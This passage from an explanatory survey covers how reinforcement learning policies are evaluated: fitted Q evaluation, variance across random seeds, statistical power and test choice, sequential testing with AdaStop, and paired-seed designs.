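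FQE has since worked on robots that act from camera images. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds a pretrained vision network and uses a second model to judge from the last image whether each recorded attempt succeeded. On simulated tasks of up to 520 steps, its estimated returns were off by 5.63%. The best alternative, which runs the policy inside a learned video simulator, was off by 54.4% because its prediction errors build up over a long episode. FQE learns from single recorded steps without generating a sequence. It also did better than the video simulators on a real SO-101 robot arm.

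The data may partly explain this success. Deng and colleagues added 25 attempts by partly trained policies to the 50 human demonstrations of each task, so the data covered more than expert behaviour. With an average error of about 6%, FQE can't reliably rank two policies that differ by 2% unless its errors on both are in the same direction.

Robot data can also make estimates too low. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) points out that attempts usually have a time limit, and one that runs out of time looks like a failure in the recording even if the robot was about to succeed. This penalises slow but persistent policies in particular. The paper's method gives a state in a timed-out attempt a better value if a similar state also appears in a successful one.

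Comparing a policy's actions with an expert's takes less work but predicts real performance poorly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a test on six robot checkpoints in which this measure had an average correlation of 0.308 with real success, compared with 0.924 for a simulator built to look like the real scene.

In medicine, there is usually no true score to check estimates against. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) therefore scores treatment policies with both FQE and importance sampling. Agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both rely on the same patient records. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), which studies ventilator settings, first keeps the 10% of checkpoints whose behaviour the data cover best, then picks the one with the highest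 FQE estimate. The first step guards against badly wrong estimates for untried treatments, but it also rules out any policy that is better because it does something doctors rarely do.

### Shortlisting and final tests

Value estimates are good enough for a shortlist when the candidates differ widely in quality and mostly choose actions found in the data. FQE is then a better choice than the agent's own critic. Running all 256 policies of one task in the study by Paine and colleagues took 25,600 episodes, while running only the top five would take 500. Testing several candidates also protects against a bad first choice. *RACE* (2026) takes the same approach for robots, ranking checkpoints against recorded successful attempts before testing any on a robot.

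Researchers should not report the winning candidate's estimate as its performance, because picking the highest of many estimates brings back the maximisation bias that FQE avoids only when it evaluates a single policy.

Real test episodes are necessary when the leading candidates have similar estimated values, when the data covers their behavior poorly, or when someone needs to know the actual return. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly once deployed, so its method uses a limited amount of real interaction to choose among the candidates and improve them at the same time.

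Even real trials can rank policies wrongly if there are few of them. If two robot policies have true success rates of 80% and 75%, and each gets 50 trials, the worse one will score higher about a quarter of the time. *AnyRank* (2026) starts from easily obtained estimates, such as simulator scores, to decide which policies need more hardware trials, and keeps testing until the ranking meets a chosen error rate. Automation can also make the trials cheaper, and the automated real-world tests in *AutoEval* (2025) closely matched evaluations run by people.

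Test episodes are most necessary for claims that one algorithm is better than another. The errors of fitted Q evaluation (FQE) depend on how much each algorithm's policies differ from the behaviour in the data, so they can favour one algorithm however many policies are compared.

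## How far do results differ when only the seed changes?

Test episodes measure one trained policy, so they don't capture the differences between seeds. Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of how large these differences can be in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained TRPO, the policy-gradient method from which PPO was developed, ten times on the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test on the difference gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$.

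A t-test divides the gap between two group averages by the standard error of that gap. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if both groups come from the same distribution. Here both groups did come from the same distribution, so a p-value this small should occur in about one comparison in 600.

### Splitting and testing the TRPO runs

Henderson and colleagues call their result an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". They most likely ran a test at many points along the two curves and averaged the results. With five runs per group, no single test of this kind could have produced both the reported t-value of −9.09 and the reported p-value of 0.0016. That t-value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002, or at most about 0.0008 in Welch's version of the test, which allows the groups to have different variances. An average of many p-values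 could reach 0.0016 if the groups were closer together at a few points. Testing the whole curve adds little evidence, because a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next.

A t-value of 9 also means that every run in one group scored higher than every run in the other, because with five runs per group the t-value cannot otherwise exceed 5.7 in size. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and only one of them puts the five best runs together. A random split therefore does this 0.8% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores.

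The split was random, according to the paper's supplement. The researchers made the same comparison for DDPG and for a second robot, four comparisons in total, and singled out HalfCheetah. The probability that at least one of the four splits separates the runs completely at a given moment is about 3%. The researchers do not report whether they drew more than one split for each comparison.

The demonstration shows that two five-run averages of the same algorithm can differ enough to look like results from different algorithms. However, Henderson and colleagues also conclude that changing the seeds can create statistically different distributions, which doesn't follow. Both groups of runs came from one distribution, so the test gave a false positive. A single example also can't show how often this happens.

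Smaller gaps are common. In another experiment in the same paper, five runs of one version of TRPO on HalfCheetah averaged 834 points with a standard error of 317, which implies a standard deviation of about 709 between runs. The gap between the averages of two such groups would have a standard deviation of about 450 points. Henderson and colleagues drew their curves with a shaded band of one standard error on each side. At any one point in training, the bands of two groups of five runs that differ only in seed fail to overlap in roughly one comparison in five. Researchers at the time often used this few runs. Of seven papers that Henderson and colleagues list, five averaged between three and nine runs, and the other two averaged only their best few runs.

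Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, repeated the demonstration with a single score per run, which makes the test easier to interpret. They compared DDPG with itself on HalfCheetah, using five runs on each side, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031. They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 DDPG runs and counted how often a test found a difference at the 5% level. With five runs per group, Welch's test found a difference in slightly more than 5% of cases. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, found one in about 10%.

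False positives are therefore only moderately more common than the 5% expected at this threshold. Colas and colleagues suggest that Welch's test gives slightly too many because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution, whereas the 42 scores seemed to have two peaks.

### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Tanaka and Mahmood studied the shape of these distributions on a much larger scale, training PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. They scored each run by its average return over all training episodes. They use the term "performance variation" for the spread of scores across runs that differ only in the seed.

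Some of the 118 distributions were roughly bell-shaped, some were skewed, with a long tail on one side, and some had two peaks. About 68% of them differed significantly from a normal distribution on a standard test. Some of these probably come from tasks that the algorithm hardly learned, where scores pile up near the bottom of the scale. On 26 of the 48 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns range from 0 to 1,000, even PPO's 95th-percentile run scored below 200.

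On the pendulum swing-up task, PPO's scores had two peaks, one near zero from the failed runs mentioned earlier and one at high scores from the other 70% or so. A simplified example with invented scores shows why the standard deviation describes such results badly. If 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0, the average is 560, which no run scores, and the standard deviation is 367. The range within one standard deviation of the average is 193 to 927, which leaves out every failed run and extends beyond the best score.

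Tanaka and Mahmood therefore measure the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs. To make tasks comparable, they divide it by the distance between the lowest and highest possible returns, $m$ and $M$:

$$\text{range} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{M - m} \times 100\%$$

In the simplified example, the range is 80%. It includes any kind of failure that affects clearly more than one run in 20, but it would miss a severe failure that affects one run in 50. A single extreme run among 100 can't change it much. For the 11 tasks without a known maximum, Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns they had observed, so those percentages would change if someone tested a stronger algorithm.

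They also applied this measure to TD-MPC2 and its predecessor TD-MPC, again training each algorithm 100 times per task. All figures in the table are percentages of the possible return.

| Algorithm | Training steps | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Range, whole training | Range, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 20.6 | 28.9 | 35.1 | 29.3 | 33.4 |
| SAC | 1 million | 22.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
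| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 18.2 | 17.5 |

The percentile columns are averages over all 48 DeepMind Control tasks. The range columns cover only the 21 tasks on which every algorithm's 95th percentile was at least 200, because an algorithm that fails every time has almost no spread. The choice of tasks changes the ranking. Over all 48 tasks, the average range (the 95th percentile minus the 5th) is 10.4 for SAC and 12.2 for TD-MPC2, so SAC looks steadier, probably because it fails consistently on more tasks.

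TD-MPC had the smallest spread of the four, even though it trained on a twentieth of PPO's data. The newer TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher median, but its weak runs were slightly worse. PPO and SAC each used the same settings for all tasks, while some of TD-MPC's settings varied with the robot.

Tanaka and Mahmood also trained image classifiers and an object detector 100 times each. The range never exceeded 5% in these supervised learning experiments, and they suggest 5% as a reasonable target. Even TD-MPC's range was more than twice that.

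They compared DQN with Rainbow, a later agent that adds several improvements to DQN, on five Atari games, using 100 runs of 50 million steps for each agent on each game. The ranges were similar, at 17.4% for DQN and 14.3% for Rainbow over all of training, and 23.6% and 20.8% over the last 500,000 steps. But Rainbow's median was 56.7% against DQN's 23.2%, and Rainbow's 5th percentile (48.8%) was well above DQN's 95th (28.4%). In this comparison, one run of each agent would usually be enough to identify the better algorithm.

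The spread between runs matters much more when the gap between two algorithms' average scores is smaller. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah 192 times each. SAC's average score was 0.93 standard deviations higher. If the scores were normally distributed, a single run of TD3 would still beat a single run of SAC about a quarter of the time.

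### Why more runs shrink the uncertainty but not the spread

Researchers often report a confidence interval for an algorithm's average score or its interquartile mean (explained in a later section). The interval shows how precisely they have estimated that value, but not how much individual runs differ. In the simplified pendulum example, where 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0, the interval for the average would be narrow around 560 with enough runs, even though no run scores near 560.

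| Number of runs | Standard error of the average | Typical 95% confidence interval for the average | 5th to 95th percentile of the algorithm's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 116 | 333 to 787 | 0 to 800 |
| 100 | 37 | 488 to 632 | 0 to 800 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 537 to 583 | 0 to 800 |

The standard error approaches zero as researchers add runs, but the algorithm still fails 30% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the interval is narrow and contains none of the runs' scores. The interval is useful for comparing the averages of two algorithms, but an engineer who plans to train one agent and use it on a real machine needs the last column.

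Tanaka and Mahmood plotted PPO's results from 100 runs and showed that the standard error and the confidence interval covered only a small part of the distribution. A reader who takes a narrow band to mean that results vary little between runs will think the algorithm is far more dependable than it is.

A few runs are not enough to measure the spread reliably. The chance that five runs all score above the true 5th percentile is $0.95^5$, or 77%, so the worst of five runs usually understates how bad a run can be. Five runs of an algorithm that fails 30% of the time would include no failure about one time in six. Colas and colleagues (2018) compared two variants of DDPG with different exploration methods. With five runs each, the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990. With ten runs each, they were 1,086 and 1,454, which reversed the order of the two variants.

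Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which widens the observed range to allow for a small number of runs. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer plain percentiles because these are easier to interpret, but accept that the accuracy of the percentiles depends on the number of runs.

### Average curves that match no run

A learning curve averaged over runs can also mislead about how learning happens. Suppose an algorithm's score jumps from 0 to 800 as soon as it discovers how to solve a task. In ten runs, seven make this discovery, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 million steps, and three never do. The average curve climbs 80 points at a time and levels off at 560. A reader could conclude that the algorithm learns gradually and ends up mediocre, although every run either jumped to 800 or stayed at 0.

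Tanaka and Mahmood found this problem in PPO's results on the pendulum task, where no run followed the course shown by the average curve and its shaded band. Each point on such a curve is a correct average, but the curve does not show how a typical run progressed.

As an alternative, they draw every run's curve faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of overall performance. On a task in which a simulated walker must stand up, PPO's returns range from about 200 to about 900 across runs. On a pole-balancing task, the 5th-percentile run of TD-MPC2 shows failures that do not appear in a plot of the average with its standard error.

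### Spread between runs and within one run

Treating each run as a single score, as above, hides how much one policy's scores vary between episodes. The 100-game tests by Clary and colleagues show this variation alongside the variation between seeds. They cover five Atari games and three policy-gradient algorithms, A2C, PPO and ACKTR.

The distribution of scores varied with the combination of algorithm and game. In one combination, all ten policies had nearly the same distribution, so someone who played only a few games with each could easily have mistaken luck for a difference between seeds. On Space Invaders, the scores had two peaks only when the researchers pooled all ten policies, so the seeds had produced policies of different quality. On Q*bert, the scores of single policies trained with A2C had two peaks, and the average, 2,425 points, was among the rarest scores. The other two algorithms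 did not show this pattern on Q*bert, so the game alone can't explain it.

On Breakout, PPO averaged 209 points with a standard error of 3.2, although its scores covered almost the whole range possible on the first level. If Clary and colleagues calculated the standard error over all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game's score was about 100 points. The standard error would then also understate the uncertainty about PPO's performance, because the 1,000 games came from only ten runs. Clary and colleagues recommend showing the full distribution of scores for several seeds.

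### Why some runs fail

Bjorck and colleagues studied why results vary between runs of DrQ-v2, a descendant of DDPG that controls simulated robots from camera images. They trained it 40 times on each of the five tasks where its results had varied most. On the walking task, most of the spread came from a few runs that failed early and rarely recovered. The scores averaged 769 with a standard deviation of 350, as they would if a fifth of the runs scored about 70 and the rest about 945.

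The paired runs described earlier had already made a bad starting point an unlikely cause. Bjorck and colleagues then tested two other explanations:

- The tasks might reward only very precise behaviour, so that an agent has to find it early or not at all. However, when the researchers replaced a growing share of a good policy's actions with random ones, its return fell gradually.
- The agent might fail because it cannot interpret the camera images early in training. To test this, they gave new agents the image-processing layers of a successful run. The average standard deviation over the five tasks hardly changed, from 181 to 174.

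Bjorck and colleagues found a better explanation in the last step of the policy network. The network computes a number $x$ for each joint, and the agent's action is $\tanh(x)$, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The learning signal that reaches the network is proportional to the slope of this function, $1-\tanh^2(x)$. At $x = 0.5$ the slope is 0.79, but at $x = 5$ it is about 0.0002. A network that produces large numbers therefore pushes every joint to its limit and receives almost no signal to correct it. All the runs they examined seemed to start this way. Most recovered, but in the failed runs the actions stayed at their limits throughout training.

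This pattern alone doesn't prove that saturated actions caused the failures. The experiments in which the researchers prevented saturation are stronger evidence.

### Attempts to narrow the spread

The simplest effective remedy was to rescale the output vector of the policy network's second-to-last layer to length 1, which limits how large $x$ can become. Bjorck and colleagues compared this remedy with other changes, using ten seeds for each.

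| Change to the agent | Average score, five tasks | Average standard deviation, five tasks | Standard deviation, walking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Rescaling in the policy network | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Rescaling in the policy network and the critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| Penalty on large values of $x$ | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Spectral normalisation (limits how strongly a layer amplifies its input) | 279 | 105 | 128 |
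| Limit on the size of each update's gradient | 351 | 188 | 425 |
| Smaller initial weights in the last layer | 279 | 199 | 444 |

The three changes that directly keep $x$ small almost eliminated the spread on the walking task, which supports the saturation explanation. With ten seeds, the differences among these three are too small to rank them. Spectral normalisation also reduced the spread but lowered the average score by almost a third. An agent can become more consistent by performing badly every time, so researchers should report any reduction in spread together with the scores.

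Bjorck and colleagues then combined the rescaling and the penalty with extra training of the image-processing layers at the start. Over 40 seeds, the average score on the five tasks rose from 405 to 594 and the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82. Most of that fall came from the walking task, where the standard deviation dropped to 6. On a task of turning an object with a finger, it fell only from 221 to 183.

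Much of the remaining spread was on tasks with rare rewards. For these, the researchers made the critic less pessimistic by averaging its two estimates in the learning target. They also continued the extra image training throughout the run. With these changes added, the combined agent's average standard deviation across 21 tasks was less than a third of the original agent's. Before these changes, the combined agent scored worse than the original on two of the tasks, though a higher learning rate helped there.

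Tanaka and Mahmood tested whether such remedies work in other algorithms. They added the same rescaling to PPO and SAC, and tried layer normalisation, which keeps the inputs to each layer's units on a standard scale. They tested each method alone and both together, with 100 runs per task. In PPO, the changes generally reduced the spread or raised the median score, and the combination worked best. In SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew.

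The difference may arise because SAC's bonus for varied actions already discourages it from pushing every action to its limit, leaving rescaling little to fix. The networks may also have contributed, since PPO's hidden layers used the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs of either sign, while SAC's used a function that is flat only for negative ones. Neither group of researchers tested these explanations. Tanaka and Mahmood kept the default settings when they added normalisation, so SAC might still benefit from it with a different learning rate.

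## How many seeds does a comparison need?

A comparison needs more seeds when the gap the researcher wants to detect is smaller or when runs of the same algorithm vary more. In Tanaka and Mahmood's Atari experiment, one run of each algorithm would usually have been enough to tell Rainbow from DQN. Most new methods bring much smaller gains, which five or ten runs are often too few to detect.

### False positives, missed differences and power

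A statistical test can find a difference between two equally good algorithms, as it did for the two groups of TRPO runs, or miss a real one. Researchers limit false positives by fixing a significance level in advance, usually 5%, and reporting a difference only when the p-value falls below it. The risk of missing a real difference is harder to control because it depends on how big the difference is. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

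The effect size is the true gap between two algorithms' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores across runs. A gap of 300 points gives an effect size of 3 if the standard deviation is 100, or 0.3 if it is 1,000.

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 new methods with five seeds per algorithm. Twenty of the methods improve the score by one standard deviation, and the other 80 change nothing. As the table below shows, a test with five seeds detects an improvement of that size 27% of the time, so the tests find about five of the 20. At the 5% level they also produce about four false positives among the other 80, and about two of those favour the new method. Roughly two in seven reported improvements are therefore false. With 20 seeds, the tests find 17 real improvements and still only about two false ones.

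Significant results from few seeds also tend to overstate the gap between algorithms. With five runs per algorithm, a t-test gives a significant result only if the observed gap is at least 1.46 times the estimated standard deviation. If the true gap is one standard deviation, most significant results will overstate it.

### The power calculation

Suppose we run each algorithm $n$ times, the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ for both algorithms, and the true gap between them is $\delta$. The observed gap between the two averages then has mean $\delta$ and standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

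At the 5% level, the test reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

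Detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes 16 seeds per algorithm, and detecting a gap of half a standard deviation takes 63. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed. With five seeds per algorithm, a comparison reliably detects only gaps of about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies this calculation to success rates, which had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds in its runs. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per version, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99, which hardly any team runs.

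The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers of runs because it assumes $\sigma$ is known. In their 2019 comparison of statistical tests, Colas and colleagues measured power directly by drawing samples from two normal distributions 10,000 times and counting how often Welch's test found the difference.

| Seeds per algorithm | Power for a gap of 0.5 standard deviations | Power for a gap of 1 | Power for a gap of 2 |
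|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |
| 50 | 69% | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | – | – |

For a gap of two standard deviations, the formula gives four seeds, but a table by Colas and colleagues shows that even five seeds give only 77% power, just short of 80%. They write that five seeds would need a gap three to four times larger than the 0.93 standard deviations between SAC and TD3, but according to their table a smaller gap would be enough.

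A common rule of thumb, from Sigaud's course slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, is to use at least 15 seeds whenever possible. By the formula, a comparison with 15 seeds can detect a gap of about one standard deviation, which is enough for a clear improvement but too coarse for a small refinement.

Comparing more than two algorithms takes more runs per algorithm. Four algorithms make six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.83%. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 2.64, and detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes 25 seeds per algorithm instead of 16.

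### Estimating the spread with a pilot study

The formula requires a value for $\sigma$, which isn't known in advance, so researchers usually estimate it from a pilot study with a few runs. In 2018, Colas and colleagues worked through an example with two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One explored by adding noise to its actions and the other to its network's weights.

With five seeds each, the variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, and Welch's test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). Using this pilot's standard deviations, Colas and colleagues calculated that five seeds would miss a gap of that size 51% of the time and ten seeds 19% of the time. They then ran ten seeds each and got averages of 3,690 and 5,323, with a p-value of 0.0037. Their calculation tested for a gap in one direction only; the two-sided formula above gives 12 seeds.

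An estimate of $\sigma$ from a five-run pilot is often far too low. If the true value is 1 and the pilot gives 0.6, a researcher who wants to detect a gap of 0.9 will choose seven seeds instead of 17, and the real power will be just under a half. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more seeds than the calculation gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, which takes less compute but estimates $\sigma$ less reliably.

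A researcher can also estimate power without assuming a normal distribution, by resampling scores from existing runs. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) did this after a five-seed test failed to separate its method from four baselines. The simulation repeatedly drew scores from the five observed seeds, multiplied the baseline's scores by 1.5 and applied the test. The test detected this difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. With 15 real seeds, the method beat every baseline with a p-value below 0.002. The power estimates are rough because they come from only five runs per method, but they suggest that the first test was likely to miss a difference of this size.

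### Which test to use

Returns are often not normally distributed, as the previous section showed, and researchers disagree about which test works best for such data. In 2019, Colas and colleagues compared six tests on scores drawn from bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and from their own runs of SAC and TD3. They shifted each pair of distributions to have the same centre, then counted how often each test reported a difference at the 5% level. An accurate test would do so 5% of the time.

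| Test | How it works | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | divides the gap between averages by its standard error | near 5%, but up to about 10% with skewed scores |
| Welch's t-test | the same, allowing unequal variances | always slightly fewer than the t-test |
| Mann–Whitney | ranks all runs together and compares the ranks | above 10% for two-peaked scores with unequal spread |
| Ranked t-test | applies a t-test to the ranks | similar to Mann–Whitney, and also high below five seeds |
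| Bootstrap | resamples the observed runs to build a confidence interval | very high below about 40 seeds |
| Permutation | shuffles the algorithm labels and recomputes the gap | high below five seeds |

The bootstrap fails with few runs because so few scores represent the full distribution poorly. With five runs per algorithm, its confidence interval is about a quarter narrower than the t-test's, so it excludes zero too often. In 2018, Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 seeds, and in 2019 they raised the minimum to 50.

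Colas and colleagues found that rank tests such as Mann–Whitney, which textbooks often recommend for scores that aren't normal, did badly when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric. Adding seeds made them worse. A rank test detects whether one algorithm's runs tend to outrank the other's, which can happen even if the medians are equal. More seeds make that difference in shape easier to detect, so a significant result becomes more likely, and it is a mistake to read that result as a difference in medians.

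The permutation test result is more doubtful. An exact permutation test's false positive rate can't exceed its significance level when both samples come from the same distribution, however few runs there are. The high rate below five seeds is therefore probably due to how the simulation implemented the test.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test, which had about the same power as the other tests and fewer false positives. Its false positive rate still exceeded 5% when scores were skewed, so they suggest a stricter significance level, such as 1%, when in doubt. By the formula, this raises the number of seeds needed to detect a gap of one standard deviation from 16 to 24.

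### Adding runs until the answer is clear

A fixed number of seeds wastes runs when the gap between two algorithms is large. Testing after every five seeds and stopping once the result is significant can save runs, but each extra test is another chance to find a difference by luck. With five such tests at the 5% level, two identical algorithms would appear to differ about 14% of the time.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure that accounts for repeated testing. The researcher chooses a batch size $N$ and a maximum number of batches $K$ in advance.

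1. Train each algorithm $N$ times and compute the gap between the total scores.
2. Shuffle the algorithm labels within each batch, recompute the gap, and repeat up to 10,000 times. This shows how large the gap would be if the labels meant nothing.
3. Stop and report a difference if the real gap is larger than almost all the shuffled ones. Each batch may use up only one $K$th of the 5% allowance, plus whatever earlier batches left over.
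4. Otherwise, train each algorithm $N$ more times and test all the scores together. After $K$ batches without a difference, conclude that the runs don't separate the algorithms.

With batches of five and at most six batches, the first batch is allowed a 0.83% chance of a false positive. Each of the 126 possible splits of the ten scores has a probability of 0.79%, so the procedure can stop after five runs each only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. A split as extreme as the one between the TRPO groups would also produce a false positive here, but the total chance of such an error over all six batches is at most 5%.

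Mathieu and colleagues tried the procedure on the SAC and TD3 runs that Colas and colleagues had published. With batches of four and at most 20 runs per algorithm, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average. Tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 to reach 80%. The saving is modest, and a researcher must still be prepared to do 20 runs per algorithm.

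A comparison needs the most runs when the algorithms perform equally well. Mathieu and colleagues also compared four algorithms on five simulated robots, with at most 30 runs each. On HalfCheetah, five runs were enough for every comparison that involved SAC. Only comparisons that detected no difference used all 30 runs. The method can also compare several algorithms at once while keeping the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons below 5%.

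That guarantee holds only when the two algorithms have identical score distributions, not just the same average. When Mathieu and colleagues simulated a steady algorithm against one with the same average but two peaks in its scores, the test found a difference up to about 10% of the time. When the second algorithm instead had a small share of very good runs, the test found a difference up to 20% of the time. They advise planning for at least 30 runs per algorithm in total, though many comparisons will end sooner. Batches can also be too small. With two batches of two runs, the first test can never find a difference because there are too few ways to shuffle the labels.

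### When paired seeds help

Another way to save runs is to train both algorithms on the same seeds and analyse the difference within each seed. If a seed produces, say, an easy sequence of starting positions, both algorithms benefit and the difference cancels the luck. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two algorithms' scores across seeds. The variance of the difference within one seed is

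$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The number of seeds needed is also multiplied by $1-\rho$. For a gap of one standard deviation, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number from 16 to 8, and a correlation of −0.3 raises it to 21.

The test must also use the pairs. A simple test flips the sign of each seed's difference in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five pairs there are 32 combinations. Even if one algorithm wins on all five seeds, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, so this test needs at least six seeds to reach the 5% level.

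Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found high correlations between two versions of a government agent in an economic simulator. Both versions learned tax policies for 100 households, but only one could also pay a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome measured.

Pairing the runs by seed made a large difference to the conclusions. In one setting, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality between 0 and 1, by an estimated 0.039. The paired confidence interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few kinds of tax system the government learns, and that adding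 a basic income only adjusts that system slightly.

In a 2021 experiment, however, researchers trained one agent, a version of Rainbow adapted to small amounts of data, 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeated all the runs with the same seeds. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, which the researchers attributed to the randomness of graphics processors. If an algorithm's run with a given seed doesn't resemble its own repeat, it is unlikely to resemble another algorithm's run with that seed.

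The two results are compatible. Sharma compared two versions of one system that differed by a single extra policy instrument, so the same seed could lead to much the same outcome in both. Two different deep reinforcement learning algorithms use their random numbers differently, and small differences grow during training. The paired runs of Bjorck and colleagues, described earlier, also barely correlated.

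Pairing requires no extra runs, but with few seeds it can widen the confidence interval. With five seeds per algorithm, the threshold is 2.78 standard errors for a paired t-test and 2.31 for an unpaired test, so pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation $\rho$ is above about 0.3. Researchers can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot study and should not assume that it is high.

### Splitting the variance into seed, map and evaluation noise

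More seeds help only if the seeds make the scores vary. Reveron-Fonseca measured this in October 2026 on a small grid world, where an agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball while ignoring a green key. The agent sees only the cells in front of it. The two architectures were an LSTM, a network with memory, and an MLP, a simple network without it.

He trained both on the same 30 seeds and measured final success on 64 test maps. The LSTM succeeded 84.0% of the time and the MLP 58.9%. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one. He then replayed every saved checkpoint three times on the same maps, with new random numbers for the agent's choice of actions. This separated the variation into several parts:

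- Seed: some training runs produce better policies than others.
- Map: some maps are harder for every agent. This part cancels when both architectures play the same maps.
- Seed and map together: a particular run may find a particular map unusually easy.
- Evaluation noise: the same weights on the same map succeed in one attempt and fail in another.

For the gap between the architectures in a single episode, the evaluation noise had a variance of 0.211. Averaged over 64 maps, this falls to 0.0033, about a quarter of the total variance per seed of roughly 0.0134. Because this total is already the variance of a difference, the formula loses its factor of 2. A 10-point gap in success needs

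$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.0134}{0.10^2} \approx 10.5$$

or 11 seeds. Replaying each checkpoint three times lowers this only to 9, because most of the variance comes from real differences between runs.

Reveron-Fonseca repeated the calculation for two other common measures. The area under the learning curve averages success over all of training. The verdict "acquired" is a yes/no measure that requires at least 75% success in each of two consecutive tests.

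| Measure | Seeds for a 5-point gap | Seeds for a 10-point gap | Seeds for a 20-point gap | Seeds for a 10-point gap, three replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 43 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Area under the learning curve | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Acquired (yes/no) | 369 | 93 | 24 | 46 |

Evaluation noise accounts for an estimated 76% of the variation in the pass/fail verdict, though this figure is uncertain because the estimated seed variance has a wide interval that includes zero. Replaying the checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Each test used 32 maps, so an agent with a true success rate of 75% would score between about 67% and 83% in most tests and could pass or fail by luck. Most LSTM runs also reached the threshold late, at a median of 170,000 of 200,000 training steps, so a single unlucky test could make them fail.

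Scoring each run only as pass or fail also discards information. If 26 of 30 runs pass, the variance of a single pass/fail result is $0.87 \times 0.13 \approx 0.11$, more than eight times the variance of the gap in final success. This explains most of the increase from 11 seeds to 93.

However, a 10-point gap means something different in each row of the table. The LSTM learned the task on 26 seeds and the MLP on none, so a few seeds would have been enough to separate these two architectures by the verdict. The area under the curve looks the most efficient measure in the table, but by the same formula it takes about seven seeds to detect the actual difference, while final success takes two or three. This is because the true gap was only 5.8 points in the area under the curve, compared with 25.1 in final success.

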